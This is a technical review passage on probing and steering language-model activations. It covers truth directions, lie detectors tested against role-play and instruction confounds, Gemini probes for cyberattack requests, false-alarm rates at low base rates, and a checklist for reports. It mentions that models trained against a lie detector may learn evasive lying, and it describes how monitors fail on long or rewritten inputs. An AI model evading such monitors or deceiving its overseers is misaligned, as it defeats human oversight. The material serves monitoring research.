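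These figures overstate how stable the direction is, because the small samples came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Suppose the pair differences scatter independently around a true mean, and let s be their total variance divided by the squared length of that mean. A sample of n pairs then has a similarity of about √[(1 + s/500)/(1 + s/n)] with the reference, while two separate samples of n pairs have a similarity of about 1/(1 + s/n). A similarity of 0.90 with the reference at n = 100 implies s ≈ 31, so two separate samples of 100 would have a similarity of about 0.76. The split-half check described earlier avoids this overlap.

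A stable direction can still be a poor one. The study also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. For the instructed prompts with no answer filled in, 10 pairs were enough for a similarity above 0.95 in most sets, yet these vectors steered no better than the rest. The average probably reproduced the contrast between the two instructions, which hardly varies from pair to pair. Vectors for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, a difference that can't be detected by resampling within one kind.

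The random starting point matters only for some methods. The mean difference has no random start, and logistic regression with a ridge penalty has a single best solution, but probes that learn how to weight tokens depend on the start. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained each of their designs from 100 random starts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Choosing the start with the lowest validation error reduced the weighted test error by a median of 0.003. The choice of design mattered far more. With a typical start, the error was 0.064 for a plain linear probe and 0.025 for the best design. However, a few designs varied widely between starts. Researchers who report the best of 100 runs should state that they selected it that way.

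There seems to be no published test of how much directions trained with causal and retention losses change with the seed. There is reason to expect a problem, because Wollschläger and colleagues found large differences between runs when they searched for independent directions, and Yu and colleagues' cone scores were erratic. A researcher should train at least five directions from different starts and compare both their cosine similarities and their effects on the output. If the vectors differ but flip the same share of answers, any of them may work for steering, but none should be described as the model's truth direction. If the shares differ too, the researcher should report the spread rather than the best run.

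### New topics and new formats

Testing a probe on a new topic is a weak test if nothing else changes. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe to detect lies about one kind of fact, such as geography, and tested it on another, such as science. Every lie prompt opened with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The paper warns that the probe may have learned this surface difference, which would carry over to any topic.

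To test whether a truth score responds to negation, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) replaced "not" with the meaningless marker "ttt". If the score changes as much for "Paris is ttt in France" as for "Paris is not in France", it is responding to an extra word rather than to negation.

#### Truth probes across 18 datasets

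The blog post *How well do truth probes generalise?* trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13B-chat, combining eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, and tested each probe on every dataset. Some datasets contained simple statements about cities. In others, the "true" answer was the correct sentiment of a review or topic of a news article. It scored each probe by recovered accuracy, which is the probe's accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained directly on the test dataset.

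From layer 13 onward, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the best probe's accuracy. The highest average, 92.8%, came from a mean-difference probe. But recovering 80% can be a poor result. If the best probe for a two-choice dataset is right 95% of the time, 80% of that is an accuracy of only 76%. Random guessing, which is right half the time, recovers 81% when the best probe's accuracy is 62%.

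The covariance-adjusted direction beat the mean difference on the dataset it came from but did worse on the others. The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. The Fisher discriminant did better there because it cancelled the effect of a city's fame, which lay along (0.6, 0.8). If the nuisance feature in a new dataset has the same variance but lies along (0.6, −0.8), the discriminant's negative second weight amplifies it, and the discriminant's AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.72. The mean difference still has an AUROC of 0.86.

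#### Lie detectors and role-play

Several groups have built probes to detect deception by a model. The best known come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested three of them, along with others, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters who deny the facts, such as a flat-earther.

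In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the character's prompt. In the second, the true and false answers both followed the character's prompt. The third used tasks in which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Own prompt | Same character prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
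|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple statements plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

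All the probes look usable in the first column, but two fall below chance in the second. The third column suggests this is because the first five probes partly track whether the model is following instructions. In their training data, honesty and obedience usually went together or were never separated.

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its perfect score in the third column is expected, since they trained it on examples where obeying meant answering wrongly. Its score of 0.976 is better evidence, because its training data contained no such characters. A probe can pass tests for known confounds and still be unreliable. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three of their confound tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

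These scores also depend on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even when it fits the character the model is playing. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs fails their test, but a researcher studying role-play might want such a probe.

#### Five probe types on three behaviours

Bajwa and Poesio compared mean differences with logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B, using activations either from the last token or averaged over tokens. They also tested a logistic probe that learns how much weight to give each token ("attention" below). Each cell gives the AUROC on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, then on new data. The new data were role-played lies for deception, real conversations for high-stakes requests, and arithmetic for sycophancy.

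| Probe | Deception | High-stakes requests | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, last token | 0.948 / 0.669 | 0.885 / 0.687 | 0.976 / 0.879 |
| Mean difference, averaged | 1.000 / 0.654 | 0.962 / 0.737 | 0.928 / 0.802 |
| Logistic, last token | 0.996 / 0.554 | 0.968 / 0.686 | 0.975 / 0.847 |
| Logistic, averaged | 1.000 / 0.706 | 0.993 / 0.774 | 0.970 / 0.825 |
| Logistic, attention | 1.000 / 0.657 | 0.996 / 0.755 | 0.974 / 0.861 |

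For deception and high-stakes requests, the drop in score on new data is larger than any difference between probe types. The drop is smallest for sycophancy, where the new data kept the training template and changed only the subject. Deception fits this pattern too, since four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on a second test set that, like the training data, paired identical answers with different system prompts.

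The sycophancy scores may be inflated because agreeing with a user who is right looks much like agreeing with one who is wrong, and Bajwa and Poesio did not check how well the probes distinguished the two. Model size may also affect the scores. Bajwa and Poesio cite an AUROC of 0.964 for Goldowsky-Dill's logistic probe on the same role-played lies in a 70-billion-parameter model.

Steering can also fail to carry over to a new kind of output. Steering with the averaged mean difference at twice the class gap pushed the model strongly towards judging ordinary conversations to be high-stakes. When the model wrote replies under the same steering, a language model's rating of how seriously they treated the situation rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10.

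#### Statements that are neither true nor false

A truth direction assigns a score to any text, including text that is neither true nor false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 16 models on statements about invented places, medicines and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They let the mean-difference probe abstain when its score did not clearly fit one class, but it still confidently labelled many invented statements true or false. Probes trained on all three classes (true, false and neither) did considerably better.

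Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also trained one direction to separate true statements from everything else and another to separate false statements from everything else. The two were not exact opposites, and they conclude that models do not store truth and falsehood as two ends of one axis. A simpler explanation is that the directions may also pick up how familiar the names are. Suppose the first coordinate represents truth and the second represents familiarity, with averages of (1, 1) for true statements, (−1, 1) for false ones and (0, 0) for invented ones. With equal class sizes, the mean difference between true statements and the rest is (1.5, 0.5), and between false statements and the rest it is (−1.5, 0.5). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, although truth lies on a single axis. Under either explanation, it is worth including invented statements in the test and being suspicious if many score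 as high as true ones.

#### A direction that transfers well

Probes can transfer well to new kinds of data. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one logistic probe per layer of Llama-3-8B, averaged the scores, and tested the probes on subject areas, languages, text generators or writing tasks absent from training. The average AUROC for each new setting ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, and for the four languages from 0.87 to 0.93. On familiar data, 10 to 100 training examples gave close to the best performance. Each transfer test stayed within one benchmark, so the change in data was milder than a move to a product's real traffic.

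The largest gap in the evidence on refined directions is how well they detect concepts. There seems to be no published AUROC, on familiar or new data, for a direction trained with causal and retention losses. Those losses don't reward separating true from false activations. ReFT-r1 detected concepts well on AxBench, but its training included detection. A refined direction should not be used as a probe until someone has tested how well it detects its concept.

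### Steering that backfires on single inputs

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also measured how steering affected the answer to each question separately. It used Llama-2-7B-chat, a mean-difference vector from 250 pairs at layer 13, and 500 new questions for each of the 36 behaviours. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, and a vector with no systematic effect would produce about 50%.

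An average effect can easily hide the questions on which the effect goes the wrong way. If the effects on single questions follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the share that go the wrong way is Φ(−m/σ). If that share is a third, m/σ is 0.43, so the standard deviation is more than twice the mean. A report that gives only m therefore leaves out most of what a user would experience.

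Like the separation between classes, agreement between the training pairs predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably. The study measured agreement as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and Δμ. Higher agreement went with larger average effects and fewer reversals. A related check divides the average length of the pair differences by the length of Δμ. This ratio is 1 if every difference is identical, and 1.41 for the earlier mix of (2, 2) and (2, −2). Behaviours that could be steered well tended to have ratios closer to 1.

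Adding instructions and worked examples to the prompts made the pair differences more alike, but steering still moved 29% to 43% of questions the wrong way, depending on the kind of prompt. The same behaviours were hard to steer with every kind of prompt, with correlations often above 0.8. The individual questions that moved the wrong way were much less consistent, and for some pairs of prompt types the correlation was negative. Agreement between pair differences can therefore flag a behaviour that will be hard to steer, but not the specific inputs that will move the wrong way.

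For a truth direction, the researcher should plot the change in log-odds for every held-out statement, marked by topic and by whether it contains "not". Changes with the wrong sign suggest a noisy direction if they are scattered across the statements. If they cluster in one group, such as negated statements, a confound is more likely. The researcher should make the same plot for classifier weights used for steering.

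The evidence for refined directions is indirect. Yu and colleagues' two-dimensional truth cones flipped every answer in four of five models, which suggests that their effect varies little across simple statements. But counting flipped answers doesn't measure how far each statement moved.

### Long inputs and Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini products. A probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway, so it needs less than one ten-thousandth of the compute required to classify each request with a language model.

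Probes failed most severely on long inputs. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of short attack requests but 99% of attack requests hidden in very long prompts, because the many ordinary tokens outweigh the few that score high. For example, if 50 tokens score 3 each and the other 900,000 score −1 each, the average is about −0.9998, almost the same as the −1 it would be with no attack.

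Taking the highest score in the prompt avoids this dilution but causes false alarms, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce an extreme score. One such probe caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. This probe is not a single direction, because a small network transforms the activations first. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

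Other changes remained difficult for the selected probe, which missed 9% of short attack requests, 26% of attacks spread over several turns, and 42% of requests that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Long conversations may also be a problem for truth directions, because a model's representations of truth can drift far during one, as Lampinen and colleagues showed in 2026 (cited by von Klinski and colleagues).

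### After further training

Further training changes a model's weights, which can shift its activations, so a stored direction may no longer fit them. The best evidence that a direction can survive this comes from *Social Priors*, where the truth direction still worked in 15 fine-tuned versions of the model. That result covers reading the truth of simple statements, not steering.

A high AUROC also doesn't show that the old threshold still works. Suppose a lie detector's scores on honest text have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms. If training raises every score by 0.5, on honest and dishonest text alike, the AUROC stays the same while false alarms rise to 3.4%.

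A probe is harder to rely on when its own score is used to train the model. A model rewarded for low scores on a lie detector may become more honest, or it may learn to lie in ways the detector misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports both outcomes. A developer who trains a model on one probe's score therefore needs other tests of honesty that were not used in training.

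After each model update, the researcher should rerun a fixed test set and check the AUROC, the false alarms at the old threshold, the steering effect and the side effects. Recomputing Δμ on the new version takes one pass over the examples, and a low cosine similarity with the old Δμ is a warning. No one seems to have published a test of this kind for refined directions. They may be more fragile, because they are trained using gradients through all the later layers of one particular version. Replacing them also requires training again.

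### False alarms when cases are rare

Most test sets contain equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but in real traffic the thing being detected may be rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 contains a lie, and a probe detects 95% of lies with false alarms on 1% of honest inputs. Among 100,000 inputs:

- 100 contain a lie, and the probe flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the probe flags 999 of them.
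- 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%.

On a balanced test set, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be right. In general, if a share π of inputs are real cases, t is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, with no loss of detection, for half the alarms to be right. Showing that a probe's rate is that low takes a lot of data, because even if it raises no false alarms on 3,000 honest inputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is 0.1%.

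AUROC can hide poor detection at low false-alarm rates, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all traffic. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests, the attention probe for high-stakes requests detected 94.4% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate on familiar data, but only 7.3% on real conversations, where its AUROC was 0.755. If 1 request in 1,000 were high-stakes, fewer than 1% of the probe's alarms on real conversations would be correct. On the arithmetic test for sycophancy, two probes with AUROCs of 0.879 and 0.861 detected 20% and 5% of cases, respectively, at the same false-alarm rate.

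Whether 9% is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. It would be unacceptable for blocking users automatically, but it may be fine for choosing which inputs to examine further. Suppose a second classifier also flags 90% of the real lies among the 1,094 alarms and 5% of the false alarms. That leaves about 86 real lies and 50 false alarms, so 63% of the remaining alarms are correct. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because both may well flag the same honest inputs.

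Kramár and colleagues similarly use a probe for the clear cases and send the uncertain ones, about 8% of inputs, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. When setting the threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

### What a report on a direction should state

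- The exact model version, layer, token position and prompt wording, and whether the direction is for reading, steering or both.
- How the examples were made, how many there are, and which known confounds they balance.
- The method and every setting tried, including layers, penalties, strengths and seeds, with the data used to choose among them.
- The cosine similarity between directions from separate halves of the data and, for methods with a random start, the spread of results over at least five seeds.
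- Results for the plain mean difference on the same data, with equal effort spent on tuning.
- AUROC on held-out examples of the training kind and, separately, on new topics, formats, lengths and languages that match the intended use.
- Scores on negated statements, on statements that are neither true nor false, and on cases where the truth conflicts with an instruction.
- For steering, the average effect, its spread, the share of inputs that moved the wrong way, and results from random directions with equal side effects.
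- Side effects on text unlike anything in the retention set, including unrelated yes-or-no questions.
- For detection, the threshold, the detection and false-alarm rates at that threshold, the number of negative examples behind them, and the share of alarms expected to be right at a realistic base rate.
- Which later versions of the model the researcher has tested, and what change in the results would require a new direction.
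- Which of these tests nobody has run.
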